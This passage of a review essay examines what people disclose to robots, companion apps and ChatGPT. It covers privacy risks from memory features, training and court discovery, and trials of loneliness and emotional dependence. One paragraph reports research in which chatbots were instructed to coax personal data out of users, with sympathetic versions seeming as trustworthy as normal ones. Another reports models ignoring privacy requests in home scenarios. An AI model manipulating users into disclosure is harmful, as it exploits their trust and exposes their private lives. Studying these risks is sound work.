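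Everyone met Pepper over Zoom, so neither study can show the effect of being in the same room as it. The researchers argue that a robot on video still offers more than a virtual agent because viewers can see that it is a three-dimensional machine, but neither study tested this by having people talk to a virtual agent. In the health interview, people wrote roughly as much to a robot over video as to one in the room. That is some reason to expect similar results from a Pepper in the living room, but not to expect it to do better than an animated face.

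The caregiver study also had no control group. People who do ten similar interviews may talk longer once they know the format, regardless of who asks the questions. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and invite others to repeat the procedure with avatars, chatbots and physically present robots. The caregiver study is the only replication on record of the 2023 study, and the same four researchers conducted both.

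It is also unclear how personal the longer answers were. Pepper's questions were deliberately mild, and nobody coded the answers for intimacy. The researchers say they do not know whether the caregivers talked about caregiving at all.

Over the five weeks, the caregivers increasingly saw Pepper as able to sense and feel, with ratings rising from about 55 to 70 out of 100, and they also said more to it. This does not fit easily with the idea that people hold back from anything that seems able to judge them, which predicts that the caregivers would have become more guarded. Either the questions were too mild to make them fear judgement, or their growing liking for Pepper, which they also rated as warmer over time, outweighed that fear.

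### Weeks with other chatbots and robots

Disclosure can also fall over time. Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis (2021) had 118 people, mostly students, chat every other day for three weeks with Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won the Loebner Prize, a contest for conversational programs, four times by 2018. After each of the seven chats, participants rated how much they had disclosed, how close they felt to Mitsuku and how good the conversation was. The scores fell over the three weeks, and feelings of friendship were low. Mitsuku was interesting at first but became predictable after the first conversation.

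*A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships*, based on interviews with 25 users of the companion app Replika over 12 weeks, reports almost the opposite. Users grew closer to the chatbot gradually, mostly in line with social penetration theory, which holds that people reveal more as they find the exchange worth the risk. Some began to confide sooner than others. Users liked Replika partly for the range of things they could do with it.

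The results of these two studies may differ for several reasons. Croes and Antheunis assigned people to talk to Mitsuku on a schedule, whereas the other researchers interviewed users of Replika, a popular companion app. People who find a companion app tedious are unlikely to sign up for 12 weeks of interviews about it, so a study of users will tend to find relationships that are going well. Mitsuku was also an older kind of program that could barely follow a conversation. Replika lets users design a visible character, so they were not confiding in a text-only program.

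There is less evidence on chatbots that run on current language models. *The impact of encouraging utterances by a human partner*, a six-week study of older adults who talked to a person or a robot, summarises a one-month experiment in which 22 adults used a companion chatbot of this kind. They kept renegotiating its role and limits. This suggests that relationships with newer chatbots can keep developing after the first few conversations, though it doesn't show whether people disclose more.

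People tire of robots as well. *The robot that stayed*, a paper about families who kept a social robot, describes earlier research in which a humanoid robot spent nine weeks in a primary school. The children were very excited at first, but played with it spontaneously less often as they got used to it. In a playroom for toddlers, another robot was no longer the centre of attention after about two months, even though it performed dance routines. *Social robot for older adults with cognitive decline* found that people talked to a robot in their home less towards the end of the trial than in the first week, although the amount then seemed to level off. These studies show that a physical body is not enough to keep people engaged, but they measured interest and talk, and none of them measured disclosure.

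A virtual body can also support a relationship over time. *Perceived human-robot relational structures* summarises a month-long experiment by Timothy Bickmore and Rosalind Picard in 2005, in which people interacted daily with a virtual human. People trusted it more, and were keener to continue, when it showed empathy and remembered personal details than when it kept to the task. Neither Blossom nor the text chatbot could remember earlier sessions, and students in both groups wanted this ability. A screen character with a memory might have done better than either.

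### Trust, novelty, boredom and the choice of rival

Growing trust is the most appealing explanation for why the students became more open with Blossom. Mutlu had suggested that people might hold back from a robot at first and open up after several meetings, and the results with both Blossom and Pepper fit this. In interviews after the trial, one student compared Blossom to "a friend or a pet", while a chatbot user complained, "There is nobody there." The same language model generated the words for Blossom and the chatbot, so any extra trust must have come from the robot's voice, movement or presence on the desk.

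However, the analysis of disclosure did not include trust, so it is not known whether students who came to trust Blossom told it more. In the health interview, people trusted the robot in the room most but wrote the least to it. Trust may matter more after ten meetings than after one, but that is a guess.

*Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* reports that the caregivers' answers grew steadily longer, which it argues is evidence against the usual novelty explanation. If people talk to a robot because it is exciting, they should say most at the beginning and less as the excitement fades. The researchers concede that five weeks may not be long enough for the novelty to wear off.

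A less common kind of novelty effect fits better. Students with Blossom were nervous on the first day and mostly found it fun afterwards. If nerves fade within days and enjoyment lasts for weeks, disclosure could rise throughout a short study and fall later. The toddlers took about two months to lose interest in their robot, four times as long as the students had Blossom.

The chatbot users, like Mitsuku's users, became less forthcoming, possibly because they were bored with text, but some of the evidence from the students goes against this explanation. The chatbot users returned on more optional days than the robot users, which bored people usually don't do. Students in both groups also tired of having only two exercises, and one complained that Blossom "always suggested to calm down". The robot users became more open even though they heard the same sort of advice.

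The chatbot users may also have run out of things to say, which is slightly different from being bored. They did about twelve sessions on average, compared with about ten for the robot users, and some said they had no topics left. That could lower the emotional content of a last session even if they still liked the chatbot.

The students' results and the health interview can be reconciled without these explanations, because the two studies compared different systems. Powers and colleagues compared a robot with an animated face that also spoke, while Kian and colleagues compared a speaking robot with silent text. A robot could easily draw out less than a speaking face and more than silent text. The tasks differed too. A person might hide bad behaviour from a robot and still tell it about exam stress, especially in an exercise designed to bring out feelings. Powers and colleagues also counted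 words, and on that measure Kian and colleagues found no significant difference between Blossom and the chatbot.

This seems the most likely reason the two studies appear to disagree. It doesn't explain why the difference between the two groups of students widened over the fortnight. Growing trust and the uneven choice of a last day are both plausible explanations for that.

### Interviews about companions with a visible body

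*If I Can See You*, published in June 2026, studied 17 people who, unlike laboratory volunteers, already confided in an AI every day. It asked them how their relationship might change if they could see their companion in the room. The researchers recruited them from Reddit forums about AI companions. Twelve described the AI as a close friend and five as a romantic partner, and most had used one for over a year.

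For three weeks, the participants kept a diary, often with photographs, of moments when they talked to the companion or would have liked to. The researchers asked them to imagine seeing it through mixed-reality glasses, which place virtual objects in the wearer's real surroundings. They then used generative AI to add the companion to the photographs, made to look as each participant wanted, and discussed the pictures with them for about an hour.

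Five participants thought people would disclose more to a companion with a more visible or humanlike body. One said that seeing and hearing the companion would make it easier to let secrets out. Another thought people would tell more to something that felt like a real friend than to a voice on a phone. Others said people would share more because of the face or a human size.

The participants also had reservations. One worried that a companion other people could see and talk to might repeat things the user had told it in confidence. Another said she would be scared if the companion moved around silently out of her sight, and wanted to hear its footsteps. Her fear resembles the wariness that Mutlu attributes to people meeting a robot, although a virtual figure could not have touched her. It suggests that feeling in control of where a body goes may matter more than whether the body is solid.

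These answers can't show whether people would disclose more, or how much more. Nobody had used such a companion, and the pictures showed each person roughly what they had asked for, which probably made the idea more attractive. Towards the end, the interviewers asked participants to rank ethical risks, including loss of privacy, and to consider how a body might make these risks worse compared with text or voice. Someone asked that question may well answer that people would reveal too much, even if they had not expected it before. Several participants were also talking about people in general, most of whom do not have a close relationship with an AI.

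Interviews can bring up circumstances that experimenters did not think to vary. In all the laboratory studies, the experimenters chose the room, but people with a companion on their phone choose where to talk to it. The woman who wanted to hear footsteps would happily text her companion from the bathtub, but would never want to see it in the bathroom or near her bed. A second participant also did not want her companion to appear in places where she expected privacy. People might tell a visible companion more in the living room, but it could still miss the conversations they prefer to have by text in places where they do not want to be seen.

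## What people tell deployed chatbots, and who can see it

People who talk to a chatbot on their own phone choose the subject, time and place, and no experimenter asks them scripted questions. Their chat logs are therefore good evidence of what people disclose in ordinary use. Someone who hesitates in front of a robot in a laboratory is probably wondering what it, or the researchers behind it, will think of them. Chatbot users also face a problem that laboratory volunteers rarely have to think about, because their words can stay on a company's servers for years and reach people they have never heard of.

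### Personal details in real chat logs

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of such logs. It covers 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million chats whose users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing what they wrote. Software that looks for identifying details, such as names and email addresses, found some in over 70% of the requests. GPT-4 labelled almost 15% as touching on other sensitive topics, such as drug use or sexual preferences.

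The 70% figure is a poor measure of self-disclosure. The software counted the names of fictional characters, and WildChat users asked for many stories. It also counted the names of companies and of colleagues mentioned in emails that users wanted rewritten. But it missed most of what people would find embarrassing, such as a question about dosing cannabis milk, because it contincluded no name or address. Mireshghallah and colleagues add that some people may have used WildChat to hide activity from OpenAI, which would make sensitive topics look more common than they are.

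More recent studies avoid that last problem by asking people to donate their full ChatGPT histories. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (*Bowling with ChatGPT*, 2026) collected histories from 300 people in the United States and Europe. Zaman and Garimella (*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, 2026) did the same in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Zaman and Hoque (*Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, 2026) looked for health information in the histories of 1,057 donors from the same four countries. People with something to hide may be less willing to donate, so these studies could miss some of the most sensitive conversations.

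| Study | Material | Share containing personal details |
|---|---|---|
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | 5,000 WildChat conversations | Over 70% with an identifying detail; almost 15% with another sensitive topic |
| Karnam and colleagues | About 138,000 conversations | 35% of conversations; 22% of exchanges within them |
| Zaman and Garimella | 1.24 million messages | 34.5% of messages |
| Zaman and Hoque | 179,057 conversations | 21% of conversations (health details only) |

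The rates differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Karnam and colleagues used European law's definition of personal data, while Zaman and Garimella used twenty categories that include habits and moods. All three donation studies used language models to label the data. When Karnam and colleagues checked their model's labels for personal data, the labels were right 79% of the time, so these rates are approximate.

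Most of what people reveal is fairly ordinary. Of the messages that Zaman and Garimella flagged, a quarter concerned work or education and 19% concerned lifestyle and habits. Another 12%, or about 4% of all messages, concerned mental state, personality and mood. Mental health and sex or dating each came up in roughly one message in 200. Intimate disclosures are a small share of chatbot use, but ChatGPT has so many users that their total number is still very large.

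The health figures also need careful interpretation. In about 40% of the conversations that Zaman and Hoque counted as containing health details, people gave their age, sex or job as background to a question about health or fitness. Another 16% described symptoms, and 8%, or about 1.7% of all conversations, mentioned a stigmatised condition such as mental illness, a sexually transmitted infection or drug use. Brazilians gave health details in a third of their conversations, and people in the other three countries in less than a fifth. Zaman and Hoque suggest that Brazilians turn to ChatGPT because public health care involves long waits. However, their labelling model could process Portuguese but not Nigerian languages such as Hausa, which may explain some of the gap with Nigeria.

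People also reveal a lot because a task requires it. Karnam and colleagues found personal data in more than half of the conversations about mental health and about half of those about physical health, but also in more than half of those about job hunting and drafting emails. Someone who wants help with a CV has to share their work history, which discloses personal facts (earlier studies called this descriptive intimacy) but doesn't involve confiding in anyone.

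### Do people open up to ChatGPT over time?

In the study by Karnam and colleagues, 60% to 70% of participants disclosed something personal in a typical month of 2023. After OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the share rose to over 90%. The researchers suggest that people were coming to trust the system more. Zaman and Garimella found no such rise when they followed each person's messages in order. On average, 52% of a person's personal messages came in the first half of their history, so people disclosed at nearly the same rate throughout.

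Heavier use could explain both results. If every message has a 22% chance of containing something personal, a person who sends five messages in a month has a 71% chance of disclosing at least once, and a person who sends ten has a 92% chance, even if both are equally willing to confide. Karnam and colleagues also found that the personal details became more varied, but people who use a chatbot for more purposes will mention more kinds of detail.

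The steady rate doesn't fit the gradual opening-up that social penetration theory predicts. Half of the donors had disclosed something within the first 14% of their history. The details may have become more intimate even though their frequency didn't change, but Zaman and Garimella didn't rate how intimate each message was.

All these people used a chatbot without a body, but ChatGPT's voice mode allows a rough comparison of speech with text. Karnam and colleagues found that people treated ChatGPT like a companion in 35% of voice exchanges, compared with 14% of other exchanges. People disclosed personal data in over 35% of companion exchanges and in about 20% of exchanges where they wanted advice or help with a task. Speaking aloud may encourage people to confide, or they may switch to voice when they already want company.

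Participants also disclosed a little more often when ChatGPT's wording was humanlike (26% of exchanges, compared with 20% otherwise). Some of that wording was sympathetic, such as saying sorry for what the person was going through. ChatGPT is likely to express more sympathy after someone describes a problem, so the disclosure may have led to the humanlike wording.

### What users think happens to their chats

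Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users and found that many disclosed personal matters even though participants, on average, doubted that their conversations would stay private. Of those surveyed, 47% said they discussed health with ChatGPT, 35% discussed their finances and 13% asked for legal guidance. Yet 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and participants considered them more sensitive than emails or social media posts.

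The gap between attitude and behaviour may be smaller than these figures suggest. Someone can discuss health just by asking for low-salt recipes, and the people who worried most may have kept quiet about their illnesses. But many users clearly disclose things despite their doubts.

One reason people confide in chatbots may be that they worry more about a friend's reaction than about a company keeping a copy. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), a student described typing long "brain dumps" to ChatGPT when overwhelmed, including fears that would be "hard for me to even share with a close friend". A friend reacts at once, and the reaction can change the friendship, whereas the consequences of leaving a copy with a company are distant and may never come. This fits the experiments on fear of judgement, in which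 people held back when an audience seemed to be present.

Zaman and Hoque cite earlier research in which most users assumed that what they typed stayed within a single chat. That assumption is wrong for anyone with ChatGPT's memory feature switched on, because it carries facts from one conversation to the next.

### Warnings, and chatbots that pry

If people disclose partly because they aren't thinking about privacy, a reminder at the right moment should change what they disclose. Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, tested this with ten computer science students, who used a copy of ChatGPT's interface for two sessions of about an hour. Their tasks included summarising emails and searching a housing contract. The researchers had planted names, addresses, social security numbers and other sensitive details in the documents.

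In the first session, eight of the ten students showed no sign of thinking about privacy and pasted in most of the sensitive details. In the second, whenever they tried to send certain kinds of information, a panel highlighted the details and offered to remove them, replace them with fake ones or make them vaguer. Of the nine students who tried to send flagged details in the chatbot's main tasks, three disguised all of them, five disguised some and one sent everything unchanged.

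By design, the panel did not flag some information, including bank account numbers and insurance IDs. Only one student tried to protect unflagged details, although four others noticed or suspected them. A warning that covers some risks may lead people to assume it covers all of them. The panel also showed students two of ChatGPT's privacy settings, which none of them had looked for in the first session. Five then used at least one, for example to stop the company from training on their chats.

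The experiment is small, and everyone had the panel in the second session, after an hour's practice with the chatbot. The secrets were invented and belonged to fictional people. Students decided what to remove mostly by asking whether the chatbot needed it for the task. That works well for a social security number in a lease, but less well for someone who wants to talk about a panic attack, because the sensitive information is what they want to discuss.

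In *Who Explains Privacy Policies to Me?*, Freiberger, Dresch and colleagues (2026) had 21 people browse an app store in a virtual-reality headset. Either a text chat or a talking virtual character answered their questions about each app's privacy policy. Both led people to rule out apps that seemed risky. Some found the character natural and engaging, but one "hated having someone stare", and several preferred text because they could reread it. The humanlike character seemed no better than text at explaining privacy, though the study was small.

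A chatbot's design can also increase disclosure. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots that either behaved normally or had instructions to seek personal data. The chatbots with these instructions obtained much more personal data than the normal ones, and over 90% of the people who talked to them gave some. By comparison, 24% of people who saw an ordinary form asking for personal information in return for a more personalised chat provided any.

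Some of these chatbots asked bluntly, and others were warm and sympathetic. The blunt chatbots collected more details than the sympathetic ones, but people found them intrusive and more often gave them false answers. Zhan and colleagues call the sympathetic approach the most effective, but these results are mixed. People trusted the sympathetic chatbots about as much as the normal ones, so their sense of safety was a poor guide to whether a chatbot was trying to collect their data.

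### Following one confession

A woman going through a divorce might type to a chatbot, "I've been drinking every night since he moved out, and the kids have noticed." She might also say the same thing aloud to a robot in her living room.

The chatbot company receives the sentence, the time and her account details. The robot's microphones also pick up her tone of voice, and its cameras may capture the bottle, the state of the room and the children on the stairs. The robot also senses people who have disclosed nothing, such as the children or a neighbour who drops in. If she confides in a virtual agent through a headset, the device records how she moves. Freiberger and colleagues cite a study in which 100 seconds of movement identified individuals among more than 55,000 people with 94% accuracy, although other researchers doubt that this works equally well across apps.

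The company then stores what she said. She can usually delete a chat, but a court can require the company to keep it. In June 2025 a US judge said OpenAI had to keep preserving chat logs for a copyright case, despite the company's privacy objections, according to Law360. A home robot could store its recordings on the device. But many home robots depend on the maker's servers, as the family robot Jibo did, so their owners may have to trust a company as much as chatbot users do.

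Other people may see what users tell chatbots and what robots record at home. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026, alleging that outside contractors review millions of chats without users' consent. A case involving robots is better established. MIT Technology Review reported in 2022 that test versions of the Roomba robot vacuum had photographed people at home, including a woman on the toilet, and that workers who labelled the images had shared some of them in online groups. The maker, iRobot, said that the people in the test homes had agreed to the recording.

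The company may also use her words to train later models. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) compares the policies of the main developers. OpenAI and Microsoft disclosed that they may train on users' chats but let people opt out, and Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would do the same. Google and Meta also reserved the right to train on chats but offered no clear way to refuse. A model trained on the woman's words could later reproduce them. Researchers have extracted names and phone numbers from older models. Anthropic says it trains its models not to repeat personal data, which lowers the risk but does not remove her words from the training data.

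If memory is on, the chatbot may save a note about her and use it in later chats. Zaman and Hoque checked the messages just before 7,051 ChatGPT memory entries were saved and found no explicit request, such as "remember this", for over 95% of them. OpenAI's help page at the time told users, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers." Users could delete entries or turn memory off, but they had to know that an entry existed. OpenAI has since introduced a system it calls "dreaming", which processes many past conversations in the background, so explicit requests probably matter even less now.

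Zaman and Hoque's figures don't support their further claim that memory disproportionately keeps the most sensitive diagnoses. They rated 3.6% of both memory entries and conversations as high-risk, and stigmatised conditions made up a smaller share of the health details in memory than in conversations. They argue more convincingly that memory records temporary states as lasting facts. A note that the woman drinks every night could remain long after she has stopped.

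Companies can also use chats to choose advertisements. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise the posts and advertisements they see. It said it would not use conversations about health and some other sensitive subjects for advertising. Under that policy, the woman's confession should not lead to advertisements for rehabilitation clinics, but that depends on whether Meta's software classifies a remark about drinking as a remark about health.

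A company may be able to infer personal facts that a user never states. Zaman and Garimella removed every message in which a person stated something like their age, gender or religion, and asked a language model to guess these facts from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country and 0.76 for gender, while always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.26 and 0.52. Some guesses were easy, since people who write in Portuguese are likely to be Brazilian.

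The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It mistook half of the women for men, often because they asked about technical subjects, and didn't correctly identify anyone over 45. Someone who tells a chatbot very little may therefore still be profiled, possibly incorrectly.

### When a court asks for the chats

In the copyright case, news organisations including the New York Times wanted to see how ChatGPT used their articles. OpenAI offered to search for relevant conversations, but a magistrate judge ordered it to hand over a sample of 20 million. On 5 January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order and rejected OpenAI's argument that complying would invade users' privacy, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. He found that the magistrate had "adequately balanced" privacy against the relevance of the documents, MLex's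 *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports.

Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three protections that the court relied on. The court had reduced the number of logs from tens of billions to 20 million, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited what the parties could do with the chats. Zaman and Garimella's results suggest that removing names and addresses protects users less than it seems to. But guessing that a writer is a Brazilian woman does not by itself identify her, and the protective order matters more for someone whose acquaintances would recognise her story.

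The users whose chats were in the sample had no part in the dispute. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argues that companies that really cared about privacy would not collect so much data. A court cannot order a company to hand over chats it no longer has. But users often want to return to old conversations, and a chatbot that deleted everything immediately could not offer a history or a memory.

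Courts can also ask for one person's chats. Bradley Heppner, a defendant in a federal fraud case in New York, used the consumer version of Anthropic's chatbot Claude to produce about 31 documents related to his defence and sent them to his lawyers. Steptoe's *Public AI Use Not Privileged* reports that the government seized the documents under a search warrant. Heppner argued that attorney–client privilege, which keeps conversations between lawyers and clients confidential, should protect them.

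Judge Jed Rakoff disagreed in February 2026. O'Melveny's *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026) gives two of his reasons: the exchanges with Claude were not confidential, and Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use it. DLA Piper's *Are AI-generated documents protected from discovery* (2026) reads the decision as covering only a person without legal training who used a public tool whose terms disclaimed any expectation of privacy. A lawyer using a confidential business version might fare better.

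A Texas court has since ruled differently, holding that privilege covered a party's use of ChatGPT in a commercial dispute, according to גיל (2026) in the Israeli newspaper Globes (*התייעצתם עם AI לפני שפניתם לעו"ד. תצטרכו לחשוף את השיחה?*). American law on this question is therefore unsettled, but even the Texas ruling would probably not help the woman in the example, because she was not preparing a legal case when she wrote about her drinking. If her husband later seeks custody of the children, his lawyers might ask for her chats.

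Such requests are becoming more common. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) quotes a Washington Post article from August 2026 on the "growing number of Americans" whose private chats have become public in court. Recordings from a home robot could presumably become evidence too, and they might include people who never spoke to it.

Data-protection authorities can act against a company even when no user has sued. In 2025, Italy's authority fined Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, €5 million. It found that Luka had lacked a proper legal basis for using people's data and had no effective way to keep children off the app. Such decisions concern how companies handle data and are separate from the newer laws on the safety of companion chatbots. They can change what a company does in future, but anyone who has already seen what a user disclosed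 will still know it.

### Feeling safe and being safe

If people are as guarded with a robot at home as they were in the health interview, they will confide in it less than in a chatbot. The robot may still collect more information about them, because a machine that moves around a bedroom can detect a prescription bottle, an unmade second bed or an overnight visitor, whether or not anyone mentions them.

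To respect privacy in a home, a robot would have to recognise what people want to keep to themselves. Shen, Li and Li (2025), in *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models*, tested sixteen language models on more than 400 simulated situations. In one type of situation, a person hides a present under a desk while talking quietly about a surprise party. The robot's task is to move everything from the desk area, but a considerate assistant would leave the present alone.

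The models often failed. When the right action depended on changing circumstances, such as whether a private meeting was going on in a room that needed cleaning, the best model picked the most suitable of three actions 59% of the time. When a task conflicted with a request for privacy, models put the task first in up to 86% of cases. The models read each scene as structured text, with no robot or camera involved, and five people with doctoral-level training judged which actions were suitable. More recent models may do better. The results do show that discretion in conversation does not guarantee suitable actions, because some of the same models performed well on an older, text-only privacy test.

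Chatbots have the opposite problem, because they lack most of the cues that make people careful, such as a face, a body, or a silence after an awkward admission. The experiments on judgement suggest that people respond strongly to these cues, which are a reasonable guide to whether someone in the room might think badly of them but don't show how long a company keeps a log or who can demand it. A robot that worked offline and recorded nothing could feel intrusive and still be much safer to confide in than a friendly chatbot.

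### Is it a fair exchange?

One defence of current practice is that people benefit from what they disclose. A doctor who doesn't know about a patient's drinking may prescribe the wrong drug, and a chatbot that knows nothing about the user can give only general advice. Most students in Nezhad and colleagues' study kept the chatbot's memory on because it saved them from repeating themselves and seemed to improve the answers. The people Tran and colleagues surveyed knew their chats were sensitive and doubted they were private, but still discussed health and money with ChatGPT. On this view, they are adults who have weighed the benefits of disclosure against the risk to their privacy and chosen to disclose.

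The main reply comes from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It holds that privacy means information moves in ways that suit the setting in which someone shared it, not that the information stays secret. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on what kind of information it is, whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it and on what terms.

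The theory separates the woman's confession to the chatbot from later uses of what she said, whereas the exchange argument treats them together. Telling a chatbot about her drinking to get help with it may be quite appropriate. If the same sentence goes to a contractor, an advertiser or her husband's lawyer, the recipient and the terms have changed, though the information and the person it concerns have not. Agreeing to trade the information for help does not mean she agreed to every later use of it.

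Tran and colleagues tested this idea by giving each participant 30 short scenarios in which their ChatGPT conversations went to someone else. The scenarios varied in the recipient, the recipient's location, the purpose, the content, whether the user had consented, and whether the sharer had anonymised the chats and removed personal details. Participants found sharing more acceptable when they had consented, when the chats were anonymised, or when personal details were removed. It made no detectable difference whether a hospital or a technology company received the chats, or whether the purpose was research or advertising.

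The results partly support the theory, since consent and anonymity are among the conditions under which information is shared. But the theory also gives great weight to who receives the information, and that didn't seem to matter. Tran and colleagues suggest that people may object to any sharing of their chats, whoever receives them. Every scenario also began after the conversations had left ChatGPT, so participants didn't compare this sharing with the original exchange, in which a user discloses something and gets help. Under the theory, that comparison should show the largest difference.

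Contextual integrity is also hard to apply to chatbots because people have not settled what kind of setting a chat is. Someone may use the same program as a search engine, a secretary and a confidant, and each role has different norms. The theory can show that a use of the data conflicts with what the user expected, but it is less helpful in deciding which expectations a company should have to respect.

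The exchange argument also has a weakness, because a fair trade requires both sides to know the terms, and few people can foresee that a message will become a memory entry or a court exhibit. Clearer warnings would help, but the students who used the privacy panel mostly protected only what it flagged. Default settings probably matter more, since several students left training switched on and most of them gave no reason.

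On average, participants in the survey by Tran and colleagues were unwilling to give a chatbot access to their search history, emails or device, either for better answers or for a subscription worth $200 a month. However, the survey measured only how willing people said they were. Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse now offer much the same trade in practice, because they work through the accounts that users connect to them.

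Such an agent can also send information to others on the user's behalf. The woman might ask hers to email her manager to explain why she missed a morning meeting. Whether her drinking appears in that email would depend on how well the software predicts what she would want her manager to know.

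## Trials and usage records on wellbeing and emotional dependence

In 2018 Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner tested whether confiding in a chatbot helps people as much as confiding in a person. They asked some participants to discuss a worry and how it made them feel, and others to describe their schedule for the day. They told some people in each group that their chat partner was a chatbot. The partner was always a person because, as Ho explains in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*, chatbots at the time couldn't respond well to emotional talk.

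In one experiment, people who talked about their feelings felt better, more optimistic and more understood than those who described their day, whether they believed their partner was a person or a chatbot. They also disclosed as much to the supposed chatbot as to the person. Believing that a listener is a machine therefore doesn't seem to cancel the benefit. But *Replika in the Metaverse* reports that only 98 people took part, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of half a standard deviation between the two partners. It also couldn't show whether a real chatbot would reply well enough to help.

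### Short-term relief and lasting loneliness

Later experiments used real chatbots. In De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues' *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), talking to a friendly, empathetic chatbot for 15 minutes reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person. Knowledge at Wharton reports that a helpful chatbot without empathy reduced loneliness slightly, and a deliberately useless one had no effect. People who talked to the empathetic version every day for a week also felt less lonely.

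Chatbots built for therapy have reduced symptoms over longer periods. In 2025 Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth published a trial of Therabot with 210 adults who had depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, depression had improved by about 0.85 standard deviations more in the chatbot group than in the waiting-list group, and anxiety by about 0.8 more. These are large effects, but comparisons with a waiting list tend to overstate a treatment's benefit. Because Therabot was built for therapy and staff monitored its conversations, the trial is weak evidence about confiding in a general chatbot that no clinician supervises.

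Relief after a conversation doesn't always become a lasting change. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial of 296 first-semester students. Every day for two weeks, they texted another new student, chatted with an AI "friend" or wrote one sentence in a journal. Chatbot users reported less negative mood than journal writers, but only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

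The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to return a person's empathy. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it. Another possible reason is that students who texted a classmate had gained a potential friend on campus.

In Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 adults spent at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. People who saw it as more humanlike reported larger effects on their social lives, but the main measure of this counted helpful and harmful effects alike, so the result doesn't show that seeing a chatbot as humanlike is bad for people.

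A much larger trial found harm. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked one group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while another group carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, gives the total as 12,365 people, half in each group. The first group became lonelier and more depressed, were less satisfied with their lives, ate more dinners alone and spent less time in person with friends and family.

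Because the researchers assigned people at random, the instruction to talk to an AI very probably caused these changes. But a trial this large can detect effects too small for any one person to notice, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its importance. Having to discuss their personal life every day, even in a notebook, may also make people dwell on their troubles, so the AI itself may not have been the problem. Fréget told Osmonbekov that the conversations might prolong rumination or reinforce grievances. A group that kept a diary would have helped to test whether the AI was responsible. The student trial had such a group, and the chatbot was no worse for loneliness than the journal.

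### The OpenAI and MIT trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, compulsive use of the chatbot and emotional dependence, which covered distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

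On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month than at the start, but they socialised less. There was no comparison group without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

In the best-known result, people who used ChatGPT more than others ended the study lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start. But participants chose how much extra time to spend. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may talk to ChatGPT for longer and also feel lonelier, and adjusting for how they felt in the first week can't rule that out. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, and the highest individual average was under 28, so the study can't show what happens to people who spend hours a day with a companion.

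The comparison of voice and text is closer to a true experiment. Among people who spent the same amount of time, voice users were less lonely than text users and less dependent, by an estimated 0.07 points on a five-point scale for the neutral voice and 0.11 for the expressive one. But the voices also made people talk for longer, about 5.6 minutes a day for the neutral voice and 6.2 for the expressive one, compared with 4.4 for text, so comparing people who talked for equally long partly undoes the random assignment. The advantages of voice also faded with longer use, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less than heavy users of text.

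Participants assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than those who could talk about anything. Among people who talked for longer, those assigned to impersonal topics became more dependent. Fang and colleagues suggest that some people come to rely on a chatbot for advice and decisions, which they can do without confiding much.

Participants who tended to become strongly attached to others, or to avoid their own emotions, ended up lonelier. Those who had used companion chatbots before, or who trusted ChatGPT more, became more dependent. Women socialised less than men by the end. Participants who heard a voice of the opposite gender were lonelier and more dependent. The evidence for this last result is a little stronger because the researchers assigned the voices at random. However, they tested many such characteristics and describe these analyses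 as exploratory.

### Emotional conversations in usage records

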